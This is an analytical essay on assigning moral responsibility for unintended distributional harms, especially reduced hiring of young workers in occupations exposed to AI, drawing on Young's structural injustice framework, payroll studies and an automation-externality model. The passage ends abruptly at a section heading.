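# Assigning moral responsibility for distributional harms that nobody intended

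## Losses that nobody intended, and what it means to be responsible for them

Distributional harm is a loss of income, wealth, work or bargaining power that falls on some people while others gain from the same process. Some of these losses are intended, as when a cartel fixes prices to take money from its customers. Many others occur without anyone intending them, when thousands of people and companies each do something lawful and ordinary and the combined effect leaves some people unable to afford a home or enter their trade. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about who, if anyone, is responsible for such losses. The debate predates the current spread of artificial intelligence (AI), and its standard cases concern housing and clothing factories, but the adoption of AI at work raises the same questions about jobs and wages.

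Much of the discussion starts from a story that the political philosopher Iris Marion Young told in *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (2003). Sandy, a single mother of two, rents a flat in the centre of an American city. A developer buys the building to turn it into condominiums. Sandy already spends more than three hours a day commuting to her job as a sales clerk in a suburban shopping mall, so she looks for a flat nearer to it. An agent at a flat-finding service searches the listings carefully and goes out of his way to arrange viewings. Most of the housing near the mall is family houses, and the flats she can afford are mostly on the far side of the city. To live there she needs a car, so she spends her savings on the down payment for one. The wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. After two months she settles for a one-bedroom flat forty-five minutes' drive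 from work. The landlord wants three months' rent as a deposit, as landlords there usually do, but she no longer has the money and the eviction date is close.

Young expected many readers to agree that Sandy suffers an injustice, but it is hard to find anyone who committed it. Sandy has a steady job, looks after her children and plays by the rules, so she has not brought this on herself. Nor is it sheer bad luck, because a shortage of cheap flats is predictable in a city with a healthy property market and little non-profit building. The agent was kind and diligent. The owner could have refused to sell, or found her somewhere else to live, but current law and custom don't require owners to do that. Young added that such a duty would change the housing system, since it would give owners more say over who lives where. The philosopher David Estlund, in *What's Unjust About Structural Injustice?*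 (2020), calls this the "innocence exercise", and calls the resulting puzzle of how something can be wrong without any culprits the "culprit problem".

Sandy's old building was falling apart, and Young says elsewhere in the lecture that landlords who neglect their buildings deserve blame and some form of punishment. Sandy's old landlord may therefore be to blame for the damp or the broken stairs, but did not cause the shortage of flats that is about to make Sandy homeless.

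The same pattern can occur in hiring. Suppose Lena has just finished training as a paralegal. Each law firm in her city has bought an AI system that sorts documents and writes first drafts, the work beginners used to learn on. No firm dismisses anybody, but each leaves its junior posts unfilled because its clients want smaller bills. The software company sold a product that works, clients pay less, and experienced staff get more done. Lena applies for eighty jobs and is rejected each time. Nobody decided that her occupation should stop taking beginners, just as nobody decided that Sandy's city should run short of cheap flats. Lena's case is harder than Sandy's in one respect. Sandy is losing a home she had, but Lena has lost a chance, and someone would first have to show that she would have had it without AI.

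### Four meanings of "responsible"

*Responsibility*, an encyclopedia entry by Johnson, retells a story that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart invented to show the different meanings of "responsible." A sea captain was responsible for his passengers' safety because that was his job. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship. Doctors found him sane, and so responsible for his actions. A court then held him responsible for the lost lives and property, which meant he had to pay. The case is easy because all four senses of the word apply to the same person.

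For losses like Sandy's and Lena's, four senses of responsibility matter: causing the loss, being to blame for it, owing compensation for it, and having a duty to do something about it. Two of Johnson's examples, a car that runs a stop sign and a company whose product has a hidden defect, can be combined to show how the four differ. Suppose a driver goes through a stop sign and hits a cyclist because her brakes fail, and the failure comes from a defect that the manufacturer had done everything possible to prevent. The driver caused the collision, but neither she nor the manufacturer is to blame for it. The manufacturer may well still owe the cyclist compensation under strict liability, which is liability without fault. A passer-by with a phone caused nothing and owes no compensation, but she owes it to the cyclist to call an ambulance.

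Steel observes in *Culpability and Compensation* that under current English private law, a person can owe compensation without being morally culpable. Someone can therefore argue that the law firms owe Lena something without calling them wicked, and a firm that proves it is blameless may still owe her compensation.

Blame and compensation are backward-looking forms of responsibility because they concern what has already happened. A duty to help put a situation right is forward-looking, and people can have it whether or not they did anything wrong. Young used the term "liability model" for the usual practice of tracing a harm to a particular agent who caused it without excuse, and she included strict liability in it. She thought the model indispensable for ordinary wrongs, but she proposed a shared forward-looking responsibility instead for what she called structural injustice, in which ordinary,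 accepted actions together deprive large groups while widening the opportunities of others. She later named this proposal the social connection model.

People arguing about such cases often go wrong by shifting from one sense of "responsible" to another. A sceptic says that nobody behaved badly towards Sandy, so no wrong took place. Others reply that society produced her situation, and so "we are responsible" for it. This is true as a claim about causes, and people may also have a duty to help her, but neither point answers the sceptic, who asked what was wrong. Estlund recommends dropping the word "responsible" altogether, which is probably too much to hope for. But saying which sense one means is easy and avoids most of the confusion.

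### When blame is in order

Philosophers usually name control and knowledge as the two conditions for blaming a person for an action, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). Blame for an outcome also requires a causal link between the person's act or omission and the harm. On one standard account, which appears in the same encyclopedia's *Moral Responsibility*, having control means that the person could have done otherwise.

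Whether someone is to blame for a harm depends partly on what they knew. John presses a button on a wall. It starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. For John to be to blame, it seems, he has to be aware of what he is doing, what makes it wrong, what may follow from it and, on some accounts, that he has an alternative. If he thought the button was a light switch, he has an excuse. But he loses most or all of that excuse if his ignorance is his own fault, say because he threw away the operating booklet unread when the gym hired him, or walked past a sign warning about the treadmill. As for what may follow, philosophers commonly require only that the agent could reasonably have foreseen the harm, not that he did foresee it.

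These conditions do not require John to have intended Mary's fall. This matters for losses like Lena's, because people usually defend those who took part by first saying that nobody meant it, and they are not excused by that alone.

A law firm that did not hire Lena controls its own hiring, within the limits set by its competitors, but not hiring in the whole city. Van de Poel and Sand, writing about climate change, call it eccentric to hold each person responsible for the whole problem, since it is beyond any individual's control, and the same goes for a single employer in a large labour market. The firm's partners probably have some idea that other firms are doing what theirs does. The case against them fails mainly on causation, because if the firm had advertised a junior post, one of several hundred applicants would have got it, and most likely not Lena.

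Jugov's (2025) review of Browne and McKeown's collection *What Is Structural Injustice?* (2024) lists three reasons Young gives for not blaming contributors: each contribution is neither necessary nor sufficient for the harm, the contributors do not intend it, and they cannot foresee it. These reasons differ greatly in strength. John's case shows that lack of intention does not settle whether someone is to blame. The claim about foresight is doubtful even on Young's own account, since she allows that well-off buyers of renovated city flats may know they are helping to displace tenants like Sandy. In her chapter of the collection, Maeve McKeown argues that housing market outcomes are foreseeable and that governments could avoid them. She cites a South Bronx programme that gave families legal aid between 2005 and 2008 and prevented eviction in 86 per cent of cases. Ignorance may be a better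 excuse where the technology is new. Van de Poel and Sand point out that, with AI, people may be unable to learn of a risk until it has come about.

The point about causes holds up best. A young professional who buys a condominium adds to the demand that makes conversions profitable, but no one can say that this purchase led Sandy's landlord to sell. Jude Browne, McKeown's co-editor, even treats untraceability as the defining mark of structural injustice. Young wrote in *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005) that contributors are still responsible in the sense that they belong to the process that causes the result, though not in the sense of having directed the process or intended its outcome.

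### Groups, and AI systems that act for someone

Young's list of people who might be responsible may be too short. Estlund asks about the officials, voters, lawmakers and lobbyists, none of whom the innocence exercise covers. Virginia Mantouvalou, a professor of labour law, develops this objection in *State-Mediated Structural Injustice* (2025), published on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association. She asks which property laws allowed an owner to evict a mother of two, and which welfare rules failed to protect her. Young's story is not detailed enough to answer these questions, so Mantouvalou adds her own about Toni, a care worker who tries to leave badly paid agency work and learns that she will lose her benefits unless she applies for more of it. Many people and circumstances contributed to Toni's poverty, but a legislature wrote the benefits rule and could repeal it.

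A group agent is an organisation, such as a state or a company, with procedures for forming its own aims and decisions. Group agents can know things, choose between alternatives and change course, which is why Young was content to treat a corporation or a government as a single agent under the liability model. An unorganised collection is a set of agents who affect an outcome together but have no shared procedure for deciding. Each law firm in Lena's city is a group agent, with partners who meet and vote, but the firms together are an unorganised collection. They could change that by setting up, say, a joint training scheme with a committee whose decisions bound them all. Until they do, they have no shared meeting where anyone could raise the question of beginners.

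In work on AI, a system's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, so each firm is the principal of the system that drafts its documents. Alignment to an individual principal means making a system reliably do what its principal wants or what serves that principal. In Lena's case, the junior posts can stay empty even if every system in the city does exactly what its firm asks, accurately and honestly. This outcome doesn't require the failures of alignment that people who worry about AI often have in mind, such as a system that deceives its user or pursues a goal nobody gave it.

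### Why the order of the questions matters

Assigning responsibility for such losses involves several questions, and answering them out of order produces wrong answers. The first questions are whether there is a loss and what caused it. If the firms stopped hiring because interest rates rose and business declined, their AI systems did Lena no harm, and a campaign against firms that use AI has the wrong target.

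Jonathan Wolff, in his chapter of Browne and McKeown, insists on distinguishing injustice from loss. In his example, millions of shoppers start to buy online and hundreds or thousands of shops lose trade, but it is open to dispute whether anyone has wronged the shops. Young gave only brief grounds for thinking that Sandy suffers an injustice, acknowledged that some people would contest them, and went on as though they were right. Anyone who does the same for Lena will not persuade a reader who thinks she has merely had bad luck with her choice of career.

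If the loss is real and unjust, it makes sense to ask whether a single contribution to it matters, and then whether anyone was negligent, meaning they failed to take the care a reasonable agent would take against a foreseeable harm. Impatient defenders of the market and impatient critics of "the system" both tend to skip the question of negligence, the former because nobody broke a rule and the latter because they think individual fault is beside the point. But John seems innocent only if we ignore the booklet. The same is true of an employer, a software company or a ministry that had good warning of a harm and a cheap way to reduce it.

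After individuals, we consider groups, because a company can be at fault even when no single employee is. When no guilty person can be found, it is tempting to invent a culprit such as "the industry", which has never decided anything. We then consider the duty to act. Someone can have this duty without being to blame, as the passer-by with the phone shows, but what it requires depends on the earlier answers, because a careless firm owes Lena something different from a firm that merely took part. Those answers also determine what we could reasonably ask of the AI systems, which serve their own principals and have no instructions about Lena, and whether the right remedy is compensation, a tax, a change in the law or a training scheme.

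## Establishing that there is a loss and that AI caused it

A loss is a shortfall relative to some standard of comparison, which philosophers call a baseline. People who disagree about AI and jobs are often using different baselines. They may be comparing the present with how things were before, how they would be now without AI, or what people are entitled to. The same outcome can be a loss against one baseline and a gain against another.

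Suppose the law firms in Lena's city employed 200 junior paralegals in 2022 and employ 180 today. The local property market has collapsed, and the firms have lost much of their work as a result. Without AI to bring down their costs, the firms could have kept only 170. They also have an agreement with the local college that guarantees its graduates 190 junior posts.

| Baseline | Posts on that baseline | Posts today | Difference |
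|---|---|---|---|
| Before (2022) | 200 | 180 | 20 fewer |
| Today, but without AI | 170 | 180 | 10 more |
| What the graduates are entitled to | 190 | 180 | 10 fewer |

A campaigner who says that AI eliminated 20 of the city's posts is wrong on these figures, because the slump alone would have removed 30 and AI saved ten of them. The graduates do have a complaint about the ten posts that the firms promised and didn't provide, but it concerns a broken agreement, and the firms would have fallen further short without AI. If business had boomed instead, and the firms would have employed 230 juniors without AI, the same fall from 200 to 180 would mean that the city had 50 fewer posts because of AI. Thirty of those posts would never have been created, so no record of job cuts would show them.

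The easy comparison, with the past, doesn't work for Lena, because she never had a job to lose. Statistics about young workers have the same problem. Most people who were 22 to 25 in late 2022 were older than that by the middle of 2026, so a fall in the number of employed 22- to 25-year-olds is mostly a difference between two sets of people. Using the past as the baseline would also count the effects of everything else that happened in between as effects of AI.

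What people are entitled to matters a great deal in deciding whether a loss is unjust, but not in finding out what caused it. For that, the baseline has to be the world without AI. But "without AI" could mean that no firm uses it, or that one firm holds back while its rivals go ahead, and the second change might make almost no difference to Lena. Another cause may also have been about to produce the same loss. Suppose a firm cancels a junior post because its software does the work, but would have cancelled it a month later because a large client left. AI was the reason the post closed, yet Lena is hardly worse off for it.

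The most obvious problem is that nobody can observe the world without AI, so economists use a stand-in, usually workers in jobs where AI can do less of the work.

### The American payroll evidence

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, an American payroll company, to follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, the firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how many of their tasks a language model could do.

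Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. The headline figure follows from this: young people's employment in exposed jobs was 19 per cent below where it would have been had it kept pace with that of their less exposed peers (89/110 = 0.81). The same gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

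The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people for exposed work, which is what happened to Lena. It did not come from more young people losing or leaving their jobs. Separations, which include dismissals and resignations, fell among young workers, and fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data on what people ask Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to do. They separated requests for Claude to do a task from requests for help with one. Young people's employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to Claude, and did not fall in the same way where people mostly ask for help. This is some of the better evidence that AI is involved, since it isn't obvious why a general slump would affect the two groups of occupations differently.

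### Why a 19 per cent gap is not 19 per cent fewer jobs

Of every 100 Americans aged 22 to 25 in the ADP records who were working in November 2022, about 57 were in the more exposed occupations and 43 in the less exposed ones. Employment then fell by 11 per cent in the more exposed group, to about 51 jobs, and grew by 10 per cent in the other, to about 47. That makes 98 jobs in total, so young people's employment at these firms fell by about 2 per cent, while employment at all ages rose by about 6 per cent.

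A gap of this size could appear even if exposed employment did not fall. If exposed employment grew from 100 to 105 while other employment grew from 100 to 130, the shortfall would again be 19 per cent.

The comparison can also count the same person twice. A graduate who would have become a paralegal but trains as a care worker instead lowers employment in the exposed group and raises it in the comparison group. She may well have lost something, but she does have a job. The comparison can understate the harm too. If many people like her crowd into care work and hold down its pay, the gap between the groups leaves out the harm AI has done to the comparison group.

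For these reasons, the 19 per cent figure isn't an estimate of how many jobs AI has destroyed. DG Trésor, the French finance ministry's economics department, concluded in 2026 that empirical studies could not yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because firms' use of AI was still modest and too little time had passed. AI can also make workers more productive and so raise demand for labour, which counteracts the job losses it causes.

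### Interest rates, over-hiring and education

When the first version of the Stanford work appeared in August 2025, economists at Google responded that interest rates were the cause (Fortune, 2026). American rates began to rise in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released, so the timing fits either explanation.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether interest rates explained the fall in young people's employment by adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to rates. At firms with records going back to 2018, young people's employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. The adjustment changed this to 17.8. But the measure of sensitivity dates from before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may not show how the 2022 rate rises affected office work. Still, the gap kept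 widening after rates had peaked and begun to fall, which is hard to explain if rates were the main cause.

Another common explanation is that technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and then stopped. The pattern persists in data without technology firms and without computer occupations, so this can't be the whole explanation. But exposed work in general did boom. Relative to the least exposed occupations, young people's employment in the most exposed ones rose by about 13 points up to the middle of 2020 and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the boom by about November 2022, and the other 17 came afterwards.

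Education is a more troublesome alternative explanation. Once Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the relative fall shrinks from about 18 points to 9. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduces it to 8 points, and that estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero. If the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, the smaller figure is more accurate. But AI may be best at the written-down knowledge that degrees teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. It is unclear from the data which is right, partly because graduates hold at most 35 per cent of the jobs in any of the least exposed occupations, so there is little to compare graduate jobs with. A gap does appear among occupations that employ few graduates, which is evidence against education being the whole explanation.

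The most serious limitation is the sample, because ADP's clients are larger than the average American firm and employ more people in exposed work. Among the youngest workers in the American Community Survey, a large official survey, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was only about 2 points between 2022 and 2024, and could have been zero. The comparable ADP figure was 13 points. The survey comparison stops in 2024 and the gap has grown since, but the evidence doesn't support applying the 19 per cent to all young Americans. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and say they don't estimate what AI caused.

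### France and Canada

The French evidence looks much like the American payroll data. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, Banque de France, October 2026) compares hiring on permanent contracts across occupations, using administrative records of people starting and leaving jobs from January 2019 to March 2026. It measures each occupation's exposure by having a language model rate how well AI could do its tasks. Between November 2022 and March 2026, permanent hires of 21- to 29-year-olds fell by 28 per cent in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5 per cent in the least exposed, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. The gap shrinks with age, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026).

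The study estimates, according to Le Monde Informatique, that the most exposed occupations now hire about 75,000 fewer young people a year on permanent contracts. If that figure is the whole fall since 2022, it compares current hiring only with past hiring. Had hiring in these occupations fallen only as much as in the least exposed ones, there would still have been about 20,000 fewer hires, so at most about 55,000 could be due to something specific to exposed jobs.

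Endings of permanent contracts also fell, by 23 per cent among young people in the most exposed occupations and 6 per cent among those in the least exposed. Suppose 20 people leave a company of 100 each year and 20 join. If only 15 leave and 15 join, the company stays the same size and nobody inside it loses anything, but five people outside lose an opening. Consistent with this, Bergeaud and colleagues found that total employment at firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms. These figures do not settle the direction of causation, however. Firms may be hiring less because AI does the work, or because nervous employees are staying in their jobs and leaving few vacancies.

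Comparing occupations in this way rules out any cause that affected all of them equally, but not a downturn that happened to hit translators and market analysts harder than nurses. The French and American results share this weakness, so their agreement is less reassuring than if the two studies had used different methods.

Statistics Canada reached a more sceptical conclusion. Its January study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment had generally grown since November 2022 regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. Its autumn study used labour force surveys from January 2006 to August 2026 and found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased separations, for young workers or anyone else. CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) gives the figures for 15-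 to 29-year-olds. Their hiring rate fell from 4 per cent to 3.3 per cent in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2 per cent to 3 per cent in the jobs where AI could most easily replace people.

If AI were the main reason young Canadians struggle to find work, those figures should be the other way round. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the study, points to American tariffs, swings in immigration and the after-effects of the pandemic. Hiring in coding-heavy jobs did fall, from 2.5 to 1.9 per cent, but it had been above 5 per cent around 2020 and 2021, and Mehdi suspects that firms had hired too many people.

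This doesn't show that AI had no effect in Canada. The 15-to-29 age band includes many teenagers who work in shops and restaurants, so it could hide a fall among new graduates. The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people had more difficulty finding work in highly exposed jobs, relative to less exposed ones, while separation rates stayed about equal. That again resembles the American pattern, but the Bank dates the change from 2019, three years before ChatGPT, so some of it must have another cause.

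### Wages and wealth

Pay has moved much less than hiring, so for now the loss seems to fall almost entirely on people who don't get hired. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base salary growth between more and less exposed jobs, for young or old. New recruits in exposed jobs start on roughly the pay one would expect. Among people who stayed at the same firm, salaries rose slightly more slowly in exposed jobs, and not only for the young. Base salary leaves out bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed work, and employers are slow to change salaries.

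A distributional harm also requires that somebody gains from the same process, and there is less evidence of this. The usual measure is labour's share of income, the part of a country's income that goes to workers as pay. Most of the rest goes to the owners of businesses and property. A fall in labour's share is not necessarily a loss to workers, though people often treat it as one.

Suppose a company produces £1 million of income a year and pays £600,000 of it in wages. With AI, it produces £1.1 million and pays £605,000, so labour's share falls from 60 per cent to 55. If the company would otherwise have stayed the same, its workers are £5,000 better off than they were before and than they would have been without AI. The owners are £95,000 better off. The workers have lost only if they were entitled to more than a twentieth of the gain, which is a question of fairness that we can't settle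 using national accounts.

Falls in labour's share are also difficult to attribute to AI. The share had been declining in the United States since about 2000, long before generative AI, so a further fall since 2022 might only continue the old trend. Stock ownership is easier to interpret. The richest tenth of American households own most of the stock that households hold, so if AI raises profits, they get most of the direct gain and someone of Lena's age gets very little. But this doesn't show whether AI has raised profits or at whose expense. An AI company's profits don't show this either, since they might come from wages its customers no longer pay, investors' money spent on data centres, or services nobody could buy before.

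The money an employer saves on a junior post can go to its clients as lower prices, to its remaining staff, to its owners or to the company that sold it the software. In Lena's city, clients got smaller bills. French firms seem to expect a different result. In a survey of some 7,000 of them that Genre and Parpais describe for the Banque de France, firms expected AI to bring larger productivity gains over the following three years and to reduce employment moderately, but they did not expect their prices to fall much. If they are right, most of the savings will go to owners, remaining staff and software suppliers. These are managers' forecasts from early 2026, so they give us reason to look for such a transfer but don't prove that one has happened.

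### What an assigner can claim now

There is good evidence that since late 2022, hiring of people in their twenties has fallen further in occupations exposed to AI than in others, both in France and at the American firms in the ADP records. It is reasonable to think AI explains part of this gap, because the gap is linked to tasks that people hand over to AI and kept widening after interest rates eased, and both facts are difficult to explain otherwise. Nobody knows how large that part is, or whether it is most of the gap. The Canadian figures are a good reason not to extend the claim to young workers everywhere, and the claim that AI has already caused mass unemployment is false on present evidence.

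Claims about older workers, pay, or a transfer of wealth from workers to owners have much less support. For now, anyone arguing for a tax on AI profits will need grounds other than an established loss of this kind.

Claims about individuals are weaker still, even if the American gap is real and AI caused all of it. Suppose 400 people apply for junior posts in Lena's city. Without AI, 100 of them would have succeeded, and with AI, 81 do. Of the 319 rejected applicants, 19 would otherwise have had a post. If we know nothing else about Lena, the chance that she is one of the 19 is about 6 per cent, and civil courts ordinarily require it to be more likely than not. The 319 have a stronger claim as a group, because 19 of them lost a job to AI, even though nobody can say which 19.

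## Tracing how separate decisions add up

If AI led to the loss of 19 junior posts in Lena's city, no law firm chose that number, because each firm decided only about its own posts. Before assigning responsibility for the total, we need to know how the separate decisions produced it, and how many posts would still have been lost if the firms had decided together.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) addresses both questions with a small mathematical model in which workers are also customers. A company that replaces staff with AI keeps everything it saves on wages, but the staff then have less to spend, and most of the lost sales fall on other companies. As a result, firms in the model automate more jobs than is good even for their own owners.

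### Ten firms with 1,000 jobs each

Suppose ten equal firms each employ 1,000 people at $50,000 a year. AI can do any of these jobs for $15,000, so a firm saves $35,000 on each job it automates, before the cost of integrating the AI into its work. That cost rises from almost nothing for the easiest job to $25,000 for the 500th and $50,000 for the hardest.

Workers spend half their income on what the ten firms sell. Those who lose their jobs recover on average 30 per cent of their pay, from new work or benefits, so each has $35,000 less. Half of that, $17,500, would have gone to the firms. The firms sell the same product at the same price, so each loses a tenth of this amount, or $1,750.

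| Symbol | Meaning | Ten-firm case |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of firms | 10 |
| L | Jobs at each firm | 1,000 |
| w | Wage | $50,000 |
| c | Cost of AI doing one job | $15,000 |
| s = w − c | Saving per automated job | $35,000 |
| k | Integration friction (the cost of integrating the hardest job) | $50,000 |
| λ | Share of workers' income spent in the sector | 0.5 |
| η | Share of lost pay that displaced workers recover | 0.3 |
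| ℓ = λ(1 − η)w | Sales the sector loses per automated job | $17,500 |

The values of λ and η and the cost of AI relative to the wage come from an illustration in the paper. The other figures are round numbers.

By automating its 500th job, a firm saves $35,000, pays $25,000 for integration and loses $1,750 in sales. This leaves it $8,250 better off, so it automates the job. But the other nine firms lose $15,750 in sales between them, so the owners of the ten firms are $7,500 worse off as a group.

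Economists call the $15,750 an externality, which is an effect on others, such as pollution, that the decision-maker does not pay for or get paid for. The worker's $35,000 loss is also an externality, and it does not appear in the owners' joint calculation either.

The same reasoning gives a general formula. Compared with a world in which no firm automates, a firm gains

L × (sα − ℓᾱ − kα²/2)

where α is the share of its own jobs that it automates and ᾱ is the average share across all the firms. The last term is the total cost of integration, which grows faster than α because the firm starts with the easiest jobs. When one firm alone automates more, the average rises by only 1/N as much, so the firm bears only ℓ/N of the lost sales per job. It stops when the next job would bring no gain:

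s − ℓ/N − kα = 0, so α = (s − ℓ/N)/k = 33,250/50,000 = 66.5 per cent.

If all the firms move together, the average rises as fast as each firm's own share, and the owners bear the whole of ℓ. Their joint profit is highest when

s − ℓ − kα = 0, so α = (s − ℓ)/k = 17,500/50,000 = 35 per cent.

(If a formula gives a result below zero or above one, the firms automate nothing or everything.)

The ten firms therefore automate 6,650 jobs when they act separately, compared with the 3,500 they would automate if they acted together. Each firm saves $23.3 million on wages but spends $11.1 million on integration and loses $11.6 million in sales, so it gains only about $0.58 million. If the firms acted together, each would gain $3.06 million.

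### Why foresight does not stop it

In the model, firms automate even though they fully foresee the outcome. The table shows what one firm gains or loses compared with a world in which nobody automates.

| | Other nine automate 35% | Other nine automate 66.5% |
|---|---|---|
| This firm automates 35% | +$3.06 million | −$1.90 million |
| This firm automates 66.5% | +$5.54 million | +$0.58 million |

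In either column, the firm earns $2.48 million more by automating 66.5 per cent. Game theorists call this a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best whatever the others do. A better forecast therefore wouldn't change the firm's choice. A promise among the firms to stop at 35 per cent wouldn't change it either, unless someone could enforce the promise, because each firm would earn more by breaking it.

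A firm that cuts back alone from 66.5 to 35 per cent keeps 315 jobs and gives up about $2.48 million, or roughly $7,900 a job. Its nine rivals together gain about twice what it gives up, because the 315 people keep buying things. Whether the firm ought to make this sacrifice is a separate moral question.

Young argued against blaming contributors partly because they cannot foresee the result. The ten firms foresee it exactly and still produce it, but none of them controls the total, because each decides about only a tenth of the jobs.

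The model also casts doubt on the common excuse that competitors left a firm no choice. Ganz (2026), in *Marx, Keynes, and A.I*, reads the paper as a version of Marx's idea that competition coerces firms into undermining the economy they all depend on. This fits the overall result, but firms in the basic model don't automate in response to their rivals' automation. Each would automate 665 jobs even if the other nine kept all their workers. Rivals matter because they bear nine-tenths of the lost sales. A single company that owned the whole market would bear the full loss and automate only 35 per cent of its jobs. With two firms the figure is 52.5 per cent, and with very many it approaches 70.

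In one extension, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas assume that AI produces more per job than a person does. Firms then also automate to win customers from each other. Because they all automate equally, none gains market share, but more people lose their jobs.

### Cooperation between owners would still cost 3,500 jobs

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call the difference between 66.5 and 35 per cent "over-automation". Automating 35 per cent is right for the owners, but the 3,500 workers who lose their jobs at that level are still $122.5 million a year worse off between them. When the firms act separately, 6,650 workers lose their jobs and are $232.75 million a year worse off. More than half of those job losses would happen even if the owners cooperated perfectly.

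The inefficiency can shrink while job losses grow. If AI cost nothing, the owners would jointly do best by automating 6,500 jobs, almost as many as the uncoordinated firms automate when AI costs $15,000. If instead integration became so easy that the hardest job cost only $17,500 to automate, the owners would want to automate all 10,000 jobs, and firms acting separately would do the same. There would be no inefficiency, but every worker would have lost their job.

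Someone who cares about the workers therefore needs an argument about fairness as well as one about waste. In the model, a planner can account for fairness by giving some weight to workers' income. In the ten-firm case, a planner who valued a dollar of workers' income at even half a dollar of profit would allow no automation.

That conclusion is too strong, because the calculation leaves out the people who buy the product. In the basic model, the firms produce as much after automating as before, and the price falls until everything sells. At 66.5 per cent automation, customers pay about $116 million less in total for the same output, so someone with a secure job elsewhere gets more for their money. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe over-automation as a deadweight loss, a loss to some people that is nobody else's gain, but they measure it in profits and wages and don't count the benefit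 of lower prices. Their result shows only that workers and owners both do worse than they would under joint restraint.

### Who spends the money, and where

The result depends heavily on the assumption that workers spend half their income in the sector. Hardly anyone spends that much on their own industry's products, and paralegals buy almost nothing from commercial law firms. If λ is zero, so is ℓ, and the firms automate 70 per cent of jobs whether they act separately or together. An agreement among the law firms to maximise their joint profit would therefore do almost nothing for Lena.

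She and others like her cut spending that would mostly have gone to shops, landlords and restaurants. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that a one-sector model understates the problem because layoffs in one industry reduce sales in all the others. But if the "sector" is the whole economy, their assumption that owners spend none of their profits in it is much harder to justify.

Relaxing this assumption in an extension of the model makes surprisingly little difference. If owners spent half their profits in the sector, each of the ten firms would automate 63.6 per cent of its jobs instead of 66.5. Some of the money saved on wages would come back as sales, but most of those sales would go to the other nine firms.

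A larger omission is firms' spending on adopting AI, which is also income for somebody. In *Monetary Policy During Technological Transformation*, Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan (2026) model an economy in which firms have to invest heavily before they benefit from a new technology. Demand and inflation rise at first because the spending comes before the productivity gains. They also find that since early 2023, American banks' lending commitments for investment have grown about 6 per cent more for firms in industries that supply the AI buildout than for the same banks' other borrowers, even though interest rates on loans to those firms rose more. AI may therefore be adding to total demand for now, but this wouldn't help a town that loses office jobs while the data centres are built somewhere else.

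In the longer run, automation's effect on spending depends on who owns the gains and what happens to the workers. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, models households that save, own shares and move between low-skilled and high-skilled work. In one scenario, automation makes it harder to move up to high-skilled work, makes existing equipment obsolete and enriches a few owners, and households consume less than they would without automation. In another, productivity rises more and ownership is broader, and they consume more. Reversing only the assumption about moving up also raises consumption substantially. Bayraktar describes the bad scenario as a stress test, not a central estimate. A rough comparison with American data puts the present economy near the boundary between the two scenarios.

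### What happens to wages and to displaced workers

The basic model also holds wages fixed. If people compete for the remaining jobs, wages should fall, which would make automation less attractive. Suppose the wage in the ten-firm case settled at $40,000. Each firm would then automate 47.2 per cent of its jobs, so 4,720 people would be displaced instead of 6,650. But the 5,280 who kept their jobs would each earn $10,000 less, so the loss would be spread over more people.

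The size of the harm depends even more on how much displaced workers recover. The figure of 30 per cent is a pessimistic illustration, not an estimate. At 80 per cent, the ten firms would automate slightly more jobs, 6,900, because lost sales would matter less to them, yet the workers' total loss would fall from $232.75 million to $69 million. At 100 per cent, there would be no externality and, on average, no loss of income. The number of jobs firms automate is therefore a poor guide to the harm they do.

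The rate of recovery depends on whether there are vacancies and who gets them. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) accounts for this by simulating a labour market in which AI systems compete with people for vacancies and, unlike people, lose no time searching. The extra unemployment was as high as 7.2 percentage points when customers bought little more as prices fell, and almost zero when they bought much more, because extra sales create vacancies. Most dismissed workers found work again, but in doing so they added to the competition for jobs.

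The simulations also give a possible reason why people like Lena lose out without anyone being laid off. When AI was much cheaper than human workers, most displacement came from layoffs. As the cost of AI approached that of human workers, layoffs stopped and all displacement came through hiring.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, also models displaced workers looking for jobs in other occupations. In its mildest scenario for 2030, AI raises unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point. In the most extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, while the economy grows by 15 per cent a year. Mass displacement could therefore happen during a boom, so strong growth would not show that displaced workers were doing well.

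### When other firms' decisions do matter

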